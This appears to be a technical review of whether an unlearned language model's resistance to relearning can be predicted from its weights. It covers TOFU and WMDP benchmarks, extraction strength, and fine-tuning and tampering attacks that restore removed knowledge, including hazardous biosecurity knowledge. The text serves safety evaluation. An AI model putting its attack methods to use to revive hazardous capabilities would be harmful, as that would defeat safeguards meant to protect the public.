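# Predicting from the weights whether an unlearned language model will resist relearning

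## What would a predictor of relearning have to predict?

Machine unlearning means editing a trained model so that it loses the influence of chosen training data and otherwise behaves as before. Large language models are mostly unlearned for privacy, copyright or safety reasons, such as to remove someone's personal details, memorised passages from a publisher's books, or knowledge that could help someone build a weapon. Training a new model without that data would also work, but it is far too expensive to repeat for every request, so developers change the weights of the existing model.

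Unlearning edits often don't last. A short run of further training (fine-tuning) can bring back the supposedly removed knowledge, sometimes even when the training text contains none of it. Researchers test for this by deliberately fine-tuning the edited model, which they call a relearning attack. Because each attack requires a training run and there are many possible attacks, some researchers have started looking for a score, computed from the weights before and after the edit, that predicts how well the edit will resist relearning.

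### Forgetting, and the model that never knew

An unlearning problem divides the training data into a *forget set*, whose influence should be removed, and a *retain set*, on which the model's behaviour should stay the same. *From Dormant to Deleted* (Siddiqui, Weller and colleagues, 2025) defines the retain set as all the training data outside the forget set. Training from a random start on the retain set alone produces the *retrained model*, which is the standard for true removal because nothing in it comes from the forget set. A perfect unlearning method would match this model using a small fraction of the compute needed for retraining.

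A low score on the forget set is only limited evidence that an edited model has lost the knowledge. The model may decline to answer while the answer stays recoverable from its weights, or it may fail on one wording of a question and succeed on another. *TOFU* (Maini, Feng et al., 2024) raised both concerns, and *OpenUnlearning* (Dorna, Mekala et al., 2025) cites work by Doshi and Stickland in which paraphrasing the inputs could raise scores on "unlearned" models tenfold.

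A stricter check compares the edited model with the retrained one. *Negative Preference Optimization* (2024) applies a statistical test to scores from the two models and treats a p-value above 0.05 (no detectable difference) as evidence of meaningful forgetting. But the test still only compares outputs, and two networks with similar outputs can respond quite differently to further training.

Siddiqui and colleagues showed this with image classifiers small enough that they could also train the retrained model as a reference. In one experiment, the forget set was a group of atypical aeroplane pictures from CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small labelled photographs. After unlearning, the models classified about 50% of these pictures correctly, and so did the retrained model. They then fine-tuned the models on the retain set only. For many unlearning methods, accuracy on the forget set rose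 to nearly 100%, while the retrained model stayed at 50%. The fine-tuning data contained no forget-set pictures, so the recovery must have relied on something that unlearning had left in the weights. This difference did not appear with typical pictures, presumably because a decent classifier recognises an ordinary aeroplane even if it wasn't trained on that picture.

The reference model also determines what counts as failure. Any model, even one that never saw the forget set, will learn it if trained on it for long enough. Siddiqui and colleagues therefore ask that an unlearned model regain no more under attack than the retrained model gains under the same attack. They chose images partly because this comparison is harder to interpret for language models, which can infer facts from other facts they were meant to keep.

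### Five edits and three benchmarks

A few unlearning methods recur in the literature. *Gradient ascent* reverses ordinary training by changing the weights to raise the model's loss on the forget set. *GradDiff* does the same but adds ordinary training on the retain set to limit the damage. *NPO* (negative preference optimisation) also makes the forget-set answers less probable, but it measures each probability against the original model's. Its gradient is the same as gradient ascent's at the start and shrinks towards zero as the answer becomes much less likely than it was. This fits the better training stability that Dorna and colleagues attribute to NPO.

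*RMU* (representation misdirection for unlearning), from Li, Pan and colleagues (2024) in *The WMDP Benchmark*, pushes the model's internal activations towards a random vector on forget text and keeps them close to the original model's on retain text. *Selective Pruning*, which Nicholas Pochinkov and Nandi Schoots proposed in 2024, cuts neurons whose response to forget data is high relative to their response to retain data.

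The first four methods make *dense* edits, which slightly change nearly all the weights they train. Selective Pruning makes *selective* edits, which strongly change a chosen few. In *Distance Is Not Enough* (2026), the preprint with most of the direct evidence on language models, Chen, Hsieh and colleagues set Selective Pruning to remove 5% of the weights in the model's feed-forward (MLP) layers. They class RMU as dense, though it fits that label less well than the other dense methods. *Feature-Selective Representation Misdirection for Machine Unlearning* (2025) describes RMU as working within a localised window of MLP layers, and Dorna and colleagues let it train only three layers at a time.

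Three benchmarks supply most of the data:

- TOFU consists of 200 fictitious authors with 20 question-answer pairs each, and the task is to forget 2, 10 or 20 of the authors (1%, 5% or 10% of the data).
- WMDP has 3,668 multiple-choice questions that probe hazardous knowledge in biosecurity, cybersecurity and chemical security.
- MUSE asks a model to forget news articles or books.

TOFU and MUSE fine-tune a model on the knowledge to be removed, so producing a retrained model only requires fine-tuning the original model again without the forget set. WMDP starts from off-the-shelf models. Nobody is going to pretrain one of those again without the biology data, so the proper standard, a retrained model, is missing in the setting where a failure would matter most.

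### Extraction strength

Chen and colleagues measure forgetting on TOFU by *extraction strength* (ES), which captures how much of an answer a model needs to see before it can finish the rest by itself. Take a question whose correct answer is T tokens long, a token being a word or a piece of one. Give the model the question and the first k tokens of the answer, and let it continue, always choosing the most probable next token. Find the smallest k for which the continuation matches the rest of the answer exactly. Then

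ES = 1 − k/T

Suppose the answer has ten tokens. The original model produces all ten from the question alone, so k = 0 and ES = 1. After unlearning, the model needs the first nine tokens to produce the tenth, so k = 9 and ES = 0.1. After a fine-tuning attack, it needs only the first four to produce the other six, so k = 4 and ES = 0.6. ΔES is the increase in ES from before the attack to after it, here 0.6 − 0.1 = 0.5. Real figures are averages over all the questions in the forget set.

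ES is a harsh measure because it requires an exact match. *Learning What to Forget* (2026) describes a model that reproduces an answer perfectly except for the last token. The model gets that token wrong however long a prefix it receives, so its ES is 0, even though nine tokens in ten may be intact. A low ES therefore doesn't prove that a model has forgotten an answer, although a high ES is good evidence of memorisation. A model that never saw the answers still scores a little above zero. Chen and colleagues report about 0.06 for retrained models on TOFU, probably because the last token or two of an answer are often easy to guess.

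ES has still done well in comparisons. Dorna and colleagues tested twelve metrics on 30 models that had been trained on the target facts in some form and 30 that had not. ES separated the two groups with an area under the curve of 0.92, where 1 is perfect separation and 0.5 is guessing. It also had the best overall rating once they added stress tests. Its weakest result was 0.68 on relearning, where 1 means that unlearned models regain their score no faster than retrained ones. So even the best-rated metric scored some models as having forgotten the facts when they had kept enough to relearn them quickly.

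A language model showed the same pattern as the aeroplane pictures. Chen and colleagues used RMU to remove 10% of TOFU from a Llama model with about a billion parameters. The edited model's ES was 0.056, slightly lower than the retrained model's 0.060, so by that measure the edit had worked better than retraining. They then fine-tuned both models for one pass over the forget and retain data together. ES rose to about 0.07 in the retrained model and about 0.70 in the RMU model.

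The other half of the measurement is *utility*, how well the model still performs on what it was meant to keep. On TOFU this is a single number that combines nine metrics, made up of three kinds of score, each taken on the retain set, on questions about real authors and on general world facts. Dorna and colleagues, who maintain the evaluation software, describe the combination as a harmonic mean, while Chen and colleagues, who use the same software, mistakenly call it a geometric mean. The mistake matters little here because one metric near zero pulls the total down under either formula. ES makes no sense for WMDP's multiple-choice questions, so Chen and colleagues use accuracy instead (25% is guessing) and measure utility with MMLU, a broad exam of general knowledge.

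### The prediction problem

Chen and colleagues write the task as a search for a function φ:

φ(M₀, Mᵤ, C_f, C_r) → one real number

M₀ is the original model and Mᵤ the unlearned one. C_f and C_r are small samples of forget and retain data. A higher φ should mean that Mᵤ is more resistant, so that less of the removed knowledge comes back when someone fine-tunes it on retain data, forget data or a mixture. φ is computed before any attack.

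The inputs to φ do not include the retrained model, because a developer who had one would not need unlearning. φ therefore has to measure removal without a reference for what successful removal looks like. The inputs also include nothing about the attack, so one number has to cover every attack, even though the same model can resist one attack and fail under another. Finally, φ has no natural unit, so converting a value of 3 into an expected ΔES requires first attacking some comparable models.

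Some of these scores require running a model on text, although people often describe them as working "from the weights alone". The L2 distance between the two models (the square root of the summed squares of the weight changes) needs only the two checkpoints, meaning the saved weights. Testing for a *loss barrier* means blending the two sets of weights in different proportions and measuring the loss of each blend, which takes sample text and forward passes, that is, running the model on the text. FRAG, the score that Chen and colleagues propose, measures whether an edit fell on weights that matter more for forget data than for retain data. They describe it as giving a score "from weights alone" because they read the unlearned weights without running them, but they also run 128 sequences from each set through the original model. Scores built on Fisher information or on the curvature of the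 loss also need gradients, and therefore backward passes.

"Attack-free" describes the whole family more accurately. The differences matter in practice because an outsider who has both checkpoints but not the forget set cannot compute a score that needs sample text. If the forget set contains private records or hazardous material, its owner has good reason not to share it.

### Scoring the score

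Since φ has no unit, researchers usually judge it by whether it puts models in the right order. The usual yardstick is Spearman's rank correlation, written ρ, which replaces each value by its rank and compares the two rankings. Here are four invented models, with ranks running from lowest to highest:

| Model | φ | Rank of φ | ΔES after attack | Rank of ΔES | Difference squared |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
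| A | 0.9 | 4 | 0.05 | 1 | 9 |
| B | 0.5 | 3 | 0.30 | 3 | 0 |
| C | 0.4 | 2 | 0.10 | 2 | 0 |
| D | 0.1 | 1 | 0.60 | 4 | 9 |

With n models and no ties, ρ = 1 − 6S / (n(n² − 1)), where S is the sum of the last column. Here S = 18 and n = 4, so ρ = 1 − 108/60 = −0.8. The sign is negative because a high φ should go with a small ΔES, so a perfect predictor would score −1. This predictor ranks the best and worst models correctly but swaps the middle two.

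Spearman's ρ depends only on rank order, so it would be the same if model D had regained 0.95 instead of 0.60, though that difference would matter a lot to anyone deciding whether to release D. With few models, a strong ρ can also easily arise by chance. Four models can be ordered in 24 ways, and four of those orderings give −0.8 or better, so a predictor that ranks at random does this well one time in six.

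### Models that resist because they are broken

Ranking models by ΔES alone would place some useless ones near the top. For example, an unedited model answers the questions correctly both before and after the attack, so its ΔES is close to zero. A small ΔES is therefore evidence of resistance only if ES was low before the attack.

The other case is a model that the edit has broken. Chen and colleagues zeroed the largest 3% of MLP weights without trying to single out those that matter for the forget set. ES fell to 0.033, well under the retrained model's 0.060, and stayed there after fine-tuning on retain data, which is nearly perfect resistance by this measure. But utility was 0.000 before the attack and 0.013 after it, against 0.593 for the retrained model. The network could not recite the forgotten answers because it had lost almost all of its abilities. A predictor that gave this model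 a high score would be right about ΔES but would not help anyone choose an unlearning method.

Collapse does not reliably prevent relearning. Gradient ascent on the same task also brought utility to 0.000 and ES to 0.033, the same scores the other collapsed model had before the attack. But here the attack, one pass of fine-tuning on retain data, restored utility to 0.596 and raised ES to 0.392.

A fair test of φ therefore has to exclude collapsed models, which requires a threshold for collapse. Dorna and colleagues discard any model that has lost more than 20% of its utility. Chen and colleagues calculate their main correlations over 30 checkpoints that they call healthy, but they don't give a cut-off. These checkpoints cover five of the study's six methods at every forget-set size, and the excluded method is presumably gradient ascent. If the retrained model's utility of 0.593 is taken as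 the starting level, the 20% rule would exclude models below about 0.47. When the task is to forget 10% of TOFU, GradDiff at 0.442 and NPO at 0.402 both fall below that threshold, so applying the rule would remove some of the checkpoints used as evidence for FRAG.

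## How do relearning attacks measure resistance, and how far does the answer depend on the attack?

Researchers judge a predictor by how well it agrees with the results of relearning attacks. Those results depend on the training data, learning rate, training length and random seed that the evaluator chooses. If different choices would rank the models' resistance differently, a predictor that does well under one attack may not do well under another.

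### What the attack trains on

Chen and colleagues run three attacks on TOFU, which train on the retain set, the forget set, or both together.

Fine-tuning on retain data alone imitates a user who keeps training a released model for ordinary purposes. As with the aeroplane pictures, any forgotten answers that return must still have been in the weights, since nobody could work out one invented author's life from the others'. If no answers return, that is much weaker evidence that they are gone, because the attack may not have changed the relevant weights.

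Fine-tuning on the forget set imitates a leak of the data that the developer wanted removed. It also teaches the model the answers, so its results are meaningful only when compared with those of the same attack on a retrained model. The same is true of the combined attack, which is usually the strongest. Chen and colleagues write that the combined attack recovers the most from every method. This is true of their averages, but when the task is to forget only 1% of TOFU, fine-tuning on the forget set alone recovers slightly more in several cases.

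Deeb and Roger (2024), in *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?*, designed a test that avoids teaching the model the answers. They define removal strictly, for facts that nobody could guess, such as whether the World Health Organization was founded in 1948 or 1949. An edit has removed such a fact only if the edited weights would be the same whichever answer was correct, apart from random variation in training. Formally, the mutual information between the edited weights and the answer must be zero.

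Nobody can measure that quantity directly in a large model, so they approximate it. They collect facts that give no clue to one another and split them at random into two groups, T and V. They unlearn both groups, fine-tune the model on T, and test it on V. Because the fine-tuning text contains nothing about V, a correct answer there is either a guess or something the edit had hidden. The result is a ratio:

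recovery rate = (accuracy on V of the unlearned model after training on T) / (accuracy on V of the original model after training on T)

For knowledge acquired in pretraining, the recovery rate was at least 88% for every method tested, including RMU, as long as the edit had reduced accuracy on retained material by no more than 5%. This ratio does not correct for guessing. If the original model scores 60% on four-option questions, a model that had lost everything would still have a recovery rate of about 42%, though that is far below 88%.

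The result was different for made-up birthdays that Deeb and Roger had first taught the model by fine-tuning. RMU still had a high recovery rate, but two other methods had rates below 35%. Those rates may reflect little more than guessing, because a model that had never seen the birthdays scored up to 31% after the same training. Deeb and Roger conclude that tests on fine-tuned facts may overstate how robust an edit is. Most of the evidence on attack-free predictors for language models comes from TOFU, which is a test of this kind.

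The held-out test can also miss hidden knowledge. If an edit hid each fact in a separate part of the network, training on T might not uncover V. Deeb and Roger tried to create a hard case for the test by making a model suppress some birthdays while keeping similar ones. Training on T still raised accuracy on V from 35% to 83%, though they are unsure how well this result carries over to more natural cases. The test also needs facts that don't imply one another, so it can't be used for skills such as coding.

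The test does distinguish between unlearning methods. *Robust LLM Unlearning Against Relearning Attacks* (Xiao, Xu and colleagues, 2026) applied it to WMDP's cybersecurity questions, with 80% of the facts in T. An RMU model's accuracy rose from 28.7% to 54.6%, close to the original model's 57.6%. The accuracy of the most resistant model compared rose only from 25.9% to 31.6%.

### RMU under three attacks

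The choice of data can reverse the ranking of unlearning methods. Chen and colleagues removed 10% of TOFU from a Llama model with about three billion parameters and then ran their three attacks on it:

| Edit | ES before attack | ΔES, retain only | ΔES, forget only | ΔES, combined |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RMU | 0.034 | +0.024 | +0.041 | +0.776 |
| NPO | 0.057 | +0.027 | +0.147 | +0.339 |
| Selective Pruning | 0.217 | +0.123 | +0.238 | +0.289 |
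| GradDiff | 0.107 | +0.290 | +0.371 | +0.525 |
| Retrained model | 0.063 | +0.001 | +0.012 | +0.012 |

RMU regains the least of the four edits after retain-only or forget-only fine-tuning, and the most after combined fine-tuning. Its ES is 0.058 after retain-only fine-tuning, slightly below the retrained model's 0.064, and both models are at 0.075 after forget-only fine-tuning. After combined fine-tuning, RMU reaches 0.810 while the retrained model is still at 0.075. RMU's utility stays near 0.67 throughout, so a recovery of general abilities doesn't explain its rise in ES.

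Spearman's ρ between the rankings of the four edits under the retain-only and combined attacks is −0.4. Four models are too few for that number to mean much by itself. But the two rankings differ, and an attack-free predictor gives each model only one score, so it cannot rank these four correctly for both attacks.

It is not clear why the combination is so much stronger than either part. Chen and colleagues point out that fine-tuning can only move a weight if the training data activates the input to that weight. This may explain why retain data alone does so little, since it may rarely activate the parts of the network that respond to forgotten content. But it does not explain why forget-only fine-tuning, which should activate those parts directly, is also weak. The amount of training probably matters too. Chen and colleagues put the forget-only attack at about 50 steps, whereas one pass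 over all 4,000 TOFU questions would take 125 steps at the batch size they mention for the retain-only attack.

Another of their results fits this explanation. On a different RMU model, with one billion parameters, the combined attack raised ES to 0.461, but an equal mix of forget and retain data raised it only to 0.087. The equal mix is presumably much smaller than the full combination, since there are nine times as many retain questions as forget ones. If so, having both kinds of data is not enough without sufficient training.

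The result also depends on the size of the model. With RMU on the billion-parameter model and the same 10% to forget, retain-only fine-tuning alone gave a ΔES of +0.235. An evaluator who ran only that attack would have found the weakness in this smaller model but missed it in the larger one.

### Learning rate, optimiser and length

Chen and colleagues also varied how the attack trains. They compared RMU, NPO and their own method, Forget-Retain Pruning (FRP), on the billion-parameter model with 10% of TOFU removed. FRP sets weights to zero if they matter much more for forget data than for retain data. These RMU and NPO models are not the ones from their main comparison, so the figures don't match across the two sets of experiments.

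The learning rate sets how far each training step moves the weights. At half the standard rate, the combined attack raised no model's ES by more than 0.04. At the standard rate, RMU's ES rose from 0.035 to 0.461, and at double the rate it reached 0.611. At ten times the standard rate it reached only 0.134, because training at that rate damaged the model. Utility fell from 0.581 to 0.445, and the retrained model lost about as much. RMU would have looked fairly resistant to anyone who tried only the lowest or the highest rate.

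Chen and colleagues then tried five optimisers, the algorithms that turn gradients into weight changes, all at that highest rate. Plain stochastic gradient descent (SGD) left RMU's ES at 0.035, while Adagrad raised it to 0.597 without lowering utility. Adafactor ruined every model, including the retrained one. They conclude that the optimiser matters more than the learning rate, but the experiment can't show that, because the same learning rate produces very different step sizes in different optimisers. SGD takes tiny steps when gradients are small, while AdamW rescales the gradients. A fair comparison would tune the rate separately for each optimiser.

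The evaluation excludes any attack setting in which no model's ES rises by at least 0.10, which leaves eight effective attacks. FRP has the lowest ES of the three edited models after each attack. The exclusion rule is sensible because an attack that recovers nothing from any model cannot separate strong edits from weak ones. But it means that an evaluator has to attack several models before knowing whether a single "resistant" result is informative.

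Longer training brings most of the knowledge back whichever method removed it. These are ES values under the combined attack at the standard rate:

| Passes over the data | RMU | NPO | FRP | Retrained model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.035 | 0.085 | 0.062 | 0.060 |
| 1 | 0.461 | 0.137 | 0.120 | 0.068 |
| 3 | 0.792 | 0.255 | 0.203 | 0.097 |
| 5 | 0.936 | 0.404 | 0.318 | 0.126 |
| 10 | 0.999 | 0.820 | 0.752 | 0.365 |

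After ten passes, the gap between RMU and FRP has shrunk from 0.341 to 0.247, and all three edited models reproduce most of the answers. But the retrained model has also reached 0.365, and it can only have learned the answers from the attack. A high ES after ten passes is therefore weaker evidence of hidden knowledge than the same ES after one pass. Relearning is most informative when it is long enough to revive hidden knowledge but too short to teach much from scratch.

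### Counting steps instead

Some researchers fix the amount of recovery and count the training steps needed to reach it. Rosati, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *Limits of Convergence-Rate Control for Open-Weight Safety*, fine-tuned models until they answered more than 60% of WMDP's biosecurity questions correctly, and stopped at 510 steps if they had not got there. Each figure below is an average over three random seeds, with learning rates as multiples of the lowest one:

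| Model | Lowest rate | 5 times | 10 times | 30 times |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No unlearning | 93 | 30 | 20 | 10 |
| ELM | 120 | 33 | 23 | 20 |
| RMU | not reached | 40 | 30 | 23 |
| GradDiff | not reached | 223 | 70 | 50 |
| TAR | not reached | 126 | 66 | 66 |

RMU appears to resist relearning indefinitely at the lowest learning rate but gives way within 23 steps at the highest. For ELM (erasure of language memory), another unlearning method, the number of steps changes sixfold. TAR (tamper attack resistance) trains a model to withstand fine-tuning by simulating attacks on it.

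Some of these defences add little resistance. The Llama model in the top row, from which nothing had been removed, started at 48% and needed 10 steps at the highest rate to pass 60%. RMU needed 13 more. Rosati and colleagues also included a model whose developers had filtered hazardous biology out of its training data, which is about as close to a retrained model as is available for WMDP. It took about 126 steps at the highest rate, but the comparison is rough because it has a different base model.

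Step counts also depend on the optimiser. With AdamW, at the highest learning rate in the table, the ELM model passed the threshold in 20 steps. With Muon, a newer optimiser, it needed 316 steps at the best of three learning rates.

### Random seeds

The average for GradDiff is 223 steps, with a standard deviation of 248, over three runs that differed only in their random seed. These figures fit two runs that took about 80 steps and one that never reached the threshold, which would count as 510. An evaluator who ran only one seed could have reported either result.

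Work on defences against harmful fine-tuning, a related problem in which the attack tries to make a safe model produce harmful output, contains similar cases. *Representation Noising* (2024) introduced a defence of that name and reported that it survived three passes of training with one seed but failed after a single pass with another seed at the same learning rate. *Model Immunization Beyond Condition Numbers* (2026) reran an attack on the same defence with three seeds and got harmfulness scores of 15.7, 44.4 and 36.9, where lower is safer. A rival method scored between 24.6 and 27.5, so the older defence was better with the first seed and worse with the other two.

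The order of the training examples alone can change the outcome of an attack. Qi and colleagues found that TAR's resistance over 1,000 steps of fine-tuning varied with how the attack shuffled its data. *Tamper-Resistant Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs* (2024), the paper that proposed TAR, confirms this in a later note. In five runs with different orders, the model held steady for about 500 steps, and then their results diverged. The note also reports that a fault in a widely used software library had been replacing users' chosen seeds with a default, so researchers who believed they had varied the order may not have done so.

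Chen and colleagues use a single seed, 42, at every stage. Large differences, such as RMU's +0.024 against +0.776, probably don't depend on the seed, but smaller ones might. Under retain-only fine-tuning of the three-billion-parameter model, RMU and NPO differ by 0.003, and another seed could easily reverse their order.

### Looking for the worst case

An attacker can keep trying settings until one works, so testing a defence under only a few settings tends to overstate its resistance. According to a review by Casper and others, cited in *TamperBench* (Hossain, Kowal and colleagues, 2026), papers that propose defences often claim resistance to thousands or tens of thousands of training steps, but the most that any defence has withstood in outside testing is several hundred.

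*Model Tampering Attacks Enable More Rigorous Evaluations of LLM Capabilities* (Che, Casper and colleagues, 2025) tested 65 unlearned versions of one Llama model against eleven attacks. Five attacks changed only the prompt, and six altered the model's weights or internal activations. The questions came from WMDP's biosecurity set, on which the original model scored 70%. The best RMU model scored 26% after unlearning, 34% under the most effective prompt attack and 57% under the most effective tampering attack. For every method that preserved the model's general abilities, fine-tuning raised the score by more than 30 percentage points within 16 steps. TAR was more resistant, and only one fine-tuning attack in nine raised its score by more than 10 points, but it had left the model barely fluent.

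Che and colleagues also used their 65 models and eleven attacks to examine how well one attack's results predict another's. They applied principal component analysis, which finds a few underlying quantities that reproduce most of the variation in a table of numbers. Three such quantities accounted for 89% of the variation in attack success. The eleven attacks therefore overlap in what they measure, which should make resistance easier to predict. But one quantity was not enough to summarize the results. The main division was between fine-tuning on relevant data and all the other attacks, and the fine-tuning attacks also differed considerably among themselves. The 65 models were mostly successive snapshots from eight training runs on the same base model, so a more varied collection might need more than three quantities.

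TamperBench, by Hossain and colleagues, is the most systematic search for strong attacks so far. It covers 21 models and nine kinds of tampering, and automatically tries 40 combinations of settings for each pair. It then keeps the most harmful result among those that lower the model's score on a general knowledge test by no more than 10%. All 21 models ended above 0.74 on a harmfulness scale from 0 to 1. The benchmark has so far measured whether models still refuse harmful requests, so its scores don't directly measure whether knowledge unlearned with RMU or NPO returns. The procedure would work for unlearning too, but testing 21 models against nine attacks with 40 trials each would take 7,560 runs.

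The limit on lost ability is needed because, without it, the search picked a version of one model whose score on the knowledge test had dropped from 59% to 18%. That version complied with harmful requests but was probably too damaged to help much with them. Damage also makes scores misleading when collapsed models do well on ΔES, but here it makes an attack look better than it is.

Hossain and colleagues also tuned two defences against a deliberately weak attack, with few steps and little harmful data. On one model, this tuning cut the harmfulness score after the weak attack from 0.56 to 0.07. Under the full-strength attack, every version of both defences scored at least 0.82. A predictor fitted to results from the weak attack would have rated a defence as resistant even though the full-strength attack defeats it.

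### Three things a predictor could predict

"Resistance to relearning" can thus refer to several different measurements. Write s(a, n) for a model's score on the forgotten material after n steps of attack a. A predictor might aim at:

- **Recovery at a fixed budget**: s(a, N) − s(a, 0) for one chosen attack and one chosen length N. ΔES is a measure of this kind.
- **Steps to a threshold**: the smallest n for which s(a, n) reaches a chosen level, as in the 60% rule of Rosati and colleagues.
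- **The worst case**: the highest s(a, n) over a whole set of attacks, counting only those that leave the model useful.

Recovery after a fixed amount of training is the simplest to measure, but it only separates models if that amount is suitable. With too little training, all the models stay near zero, and with too much, they all approach full recovery. Counting the steps needed to reach a recovery threshold avoids the problem of too much training but worsens the problem of too little, because every model that fails to reach the threshold gets the same value. For example, at the lowest learning rate, Rosati and colleagues record 510 steps for both RMU and TAR, though RMU had climbed to 56% by then and TAR only to 31%.

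A step count is also hard to interpret by itself. Deeb and Roger object that if a model recovers in, say, 50 steps, that number doesn't show whether the edit hid the knowledge or removed it. Timing a retrained model as well provides a comparison. Mandal and Gottwald (2025) did this with image generators in *UNO*. On handwritten digits, their unlearned model took longer to recover than the retrained one, which suggests real removal. On photographs of faces it recovered faster, so some of the knowledge had remained. Some edits also slow down fine-tuning by rescaling the weights without removing any knowledge, and they would score well on this measure.

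The worst case matters most to someone who publishes a model's weights, because they can't choose which attack others will run. But a measured worst case covers only the attacks tried so far, so a predictor that matches it perfectly could still be wrong once someone finds a better attack.

Chen and colleagues' main correlations for FRAG and for L2 distance use recovery at a fixed budget, measured as ΔES after one pass of the combined attack. This attack is a reasonable choice because it is usually the strongest of their three. They report no correlation for the number of steps to a recovery threshold or for the worst case over many attacks.

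## Does it help to know how far the weights moved?

The simplest attack-free predictor is the L2 distance between the original model and the unlearned one:

‖ΔW‖₂ = √(sum of all squared weight changes)

If a model has only two weights and they change by 3 and 4, the weights have moved a distance of 5. But you can't tell from the distance how the change is spread over the model. The distance is 1 whether one weight changes by 1 or a million weights change by 0.001 each.

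Siddiqui and colleagues studied image classifiers and proposed using the distance the weights moved to predict resistance to relearning. Chen and colleagues then tried this on language models, where it worked much worse.

### Distance in image classifiers

Siddiqui and colleagues worked mainly with ResNet-18, a small image network with about 11 million weights, which they trained on CIFAR-10's 50,000 training pictures. Their forget set was 500 atypical aeroplanes, a tenth of that class. They ran ten existing unlearning methods for 100 passes over the data. The relearning attack made ten passes over the retain set plus 0, 10 or 100 of the forget pictures. They then measured accuracy on the forget pictures that the attack didn't use.

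The recovery to nearly 100% after retain-only fine-tuning was clearest for Random Relabeling, SCRUB and Circuit Breakers. Random Relabeling trains the network to give random labels to the forget pictures. SCRUB pushes the network's outputs on those pictures away from the original model's, and Circuit Breakers does the same to the network's internal representations. Catastrophic Forgetting and L1-Sparse resisted the recovery better. Catastrophic Forgetting keeps training on the retain set with weight decay, a penalty that shrinks the weights, and L1-Sparse uses a related penalty that drives many weights to zero.

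The distances followed the same pattern. Random Relabeling, SCRUB and Circuit Breakers barely moved the weights, while Catastrophic Forgetting and L1-Sparse moved them farther. Siddiqui and colleagues argue that methods that act only on outputs or representations should generally be fragile, because they don't force the weights to move far.

The ten methods differ in more than distance, so this pattern could have other causes. A better test is to move the weights on purpose and see whether resistance improves. Siddiqui and colleagues built two methods that do this. Weight Distortion adds random Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 0.02 to every weight, then trains the network on the retain set. Across 11 million weights, the noise alone produces a distance of about 66. Weight Dist Reg trains on the retain set with an extra loss term that pushes the weights away from the original model.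 Neither method trains on the forget pictures.

These two methods produced the largest distances and resisted relearning much better than the earlier ones. The ranking of methods was similar when the forget set contained 500 atypical pictures from all ten classes. Applying Weight Dist Reg after other unlearning methods also made most of the resulting models much more resistant. Applying TAR, which its developers designed for this purpose, did not increase resistance.

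The methods that resisted relearning best also had the lowest accuracy on new test pictures, which Siddiqui and colleagues describe as a basic trade-off. This makes their result harder to interpret, because some of the resistance could come from damage that training on the retain set didn't repair. Comparing methods at equal test accuracy would help show whether it does.

Siddiqui and colleagues also compare distance with resistance only by looking at plots, without calculating a correlation. When they switched to ResNet-34, which has about twice as many weights, and kept the old settings, Weight Dist Reg became vulnerable to relearning. Its test accuracy was higher than in the other experiments, so the settings may have been too weak for the larger network. This failure would fit the distance hypothesis if the weights had also moved less, but the paper gives no distances for ResNet-34. The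 appendix that reports this result also lists Weight Dist Reg among the robust methods, which is probably a slip for Weight Distortion.

### The loss barrier

Siddiqui and colleagues also examined what lies between the original and unlearned models. Blend the original weights θ₀ with the unlearned weights θᵤ:

θ(t) = (1 − t)θ₀ + tθᵤ

As t goes from 0 to 1, the blend moves in a straight line from one model to the other. If the loss rises along the way, there is a loss barrier, and if it doesn't, the models are linearly connected.

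A tiny network shows how a barrier can arise. It has two weights, a and b, and multiplies its input by ab. Its task is to return the input unchanged, so for an input of 1 its loss is (1 − ab)². Setting both weights to 1 solves the task, and so does setting both to −1. These are the blends between the two solutions:

| t | a and b | ab | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 0.25 | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.56 |
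| 0.5 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 0.75 | −0.5 | 0.25 | 0.56 |
| 1 | −1 | 1 | 0 |

The barrier has height 1 and the two models are √(2² + 2²) ≈ 2.8 apart, yet they compute exactly the same function. So neither a barrier nor a distance is enough by itself to show that a model has lost anything.

In the vision study, the barrier did separate resistant models from fragile ones. Siddiqui and colleagues plotted accuracy along the path, where a barrier appears as a dip. They found one between the original and retrained models, even though both started from the same random weights. Catastrophic Forgetting and L1-Sparse also produced barriers, but SCRUB did not.

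Siddiqui and colleagues then tried to create a barrier deliberately, using connectivity-based fine-tuning (CBFT), a method from earlier work by Lubana and others. CBFT keeps the loss on the retain set low for the edited model while raising the loss of the blend halfway between the edited and original models. It produced the largest barrier of any method they compared, but it moved the weights only a short distance, and on CIFAR-10 it resisted relearning less well than Weight Distortion and Weight Dist Reg. They conclude that distance is the more reliable predictor. The barrier still had some value, since CBFT resisted well on CIFAR-100, a similar dataset with 100 classes, and made other methods' models more resistant when applied as a second stage.

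On TOFU, the barrier was almost no help. Chen and colleagues measured it for versions of the billion-parameter Llama model and found it was 0.000 for all 42 checkpoints made with GradDiff, NPO, RMU and FRP. Only four checkpoints, all made with Selective Pruning, had a barrier, with heights from 0.076 to 0.387. RMU and FRP therefore get the same score, although their resistance is very different. With 10% of TOFU removed, the combined attack raised ES by 0.644 in the RMU model and by 0.059 in the FRP model. It raised ES by 0.144 in the Selective Pruning model, more than in the FRP model, even though Selective Pruning was the only method with a barrier.

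Part of the problem may be the definition of connectivity. Cheng and Amiri (2026), in *Understanding Machine Unlearning Through the Lens of Mode Connectivity*, use two definitions that can give different results. Their formal condition for connectivity compares the loss at each point with a straight line between the losses of the two endpoints, but the barrier heights they report include only a rise above the worse endpoint. Suppose the loss on forget data is 0.1 in the original model, 2.4 halfway and 3.1 in the unlearned model. The halfway loss is 0.8 above the straight line but below the worse endpoint.

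Chen and colleagues write their barrier as B_f and say that the loss curves have no upward bump. This suggests that they looked for a rise in the forget loss above the higher endpoint. If so, any edit that steadily raises the forget loss will score zero, whether or not the knowledge can come back. A barrier in the retain loss might be more informative, but they don't report one.

Cheng and Amiri studied paths between models on TOFU, MUSE, WMDP and three classification datasets. On the straight path from the original model to the unlearned one, forgetting was not proportional to how far the weights had moved, even though the path covered only a single edit. The blended model behaved much like the original over a large part of the path, and then most of the forgetting happened over a short stretch. On MUSE, word-for-word recall fell earlier than knowledge of the content.

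A path without barriers can also connect models that differ in important ways. Along one such path between two RMU models that had unlearned MUSE's news articles, the scores for forgetting and retained knowledge hardly changed, but a privacy score ranged from +100 to −100. The privacy score is based on whether an outsider can detect that a model was trained on the articles.

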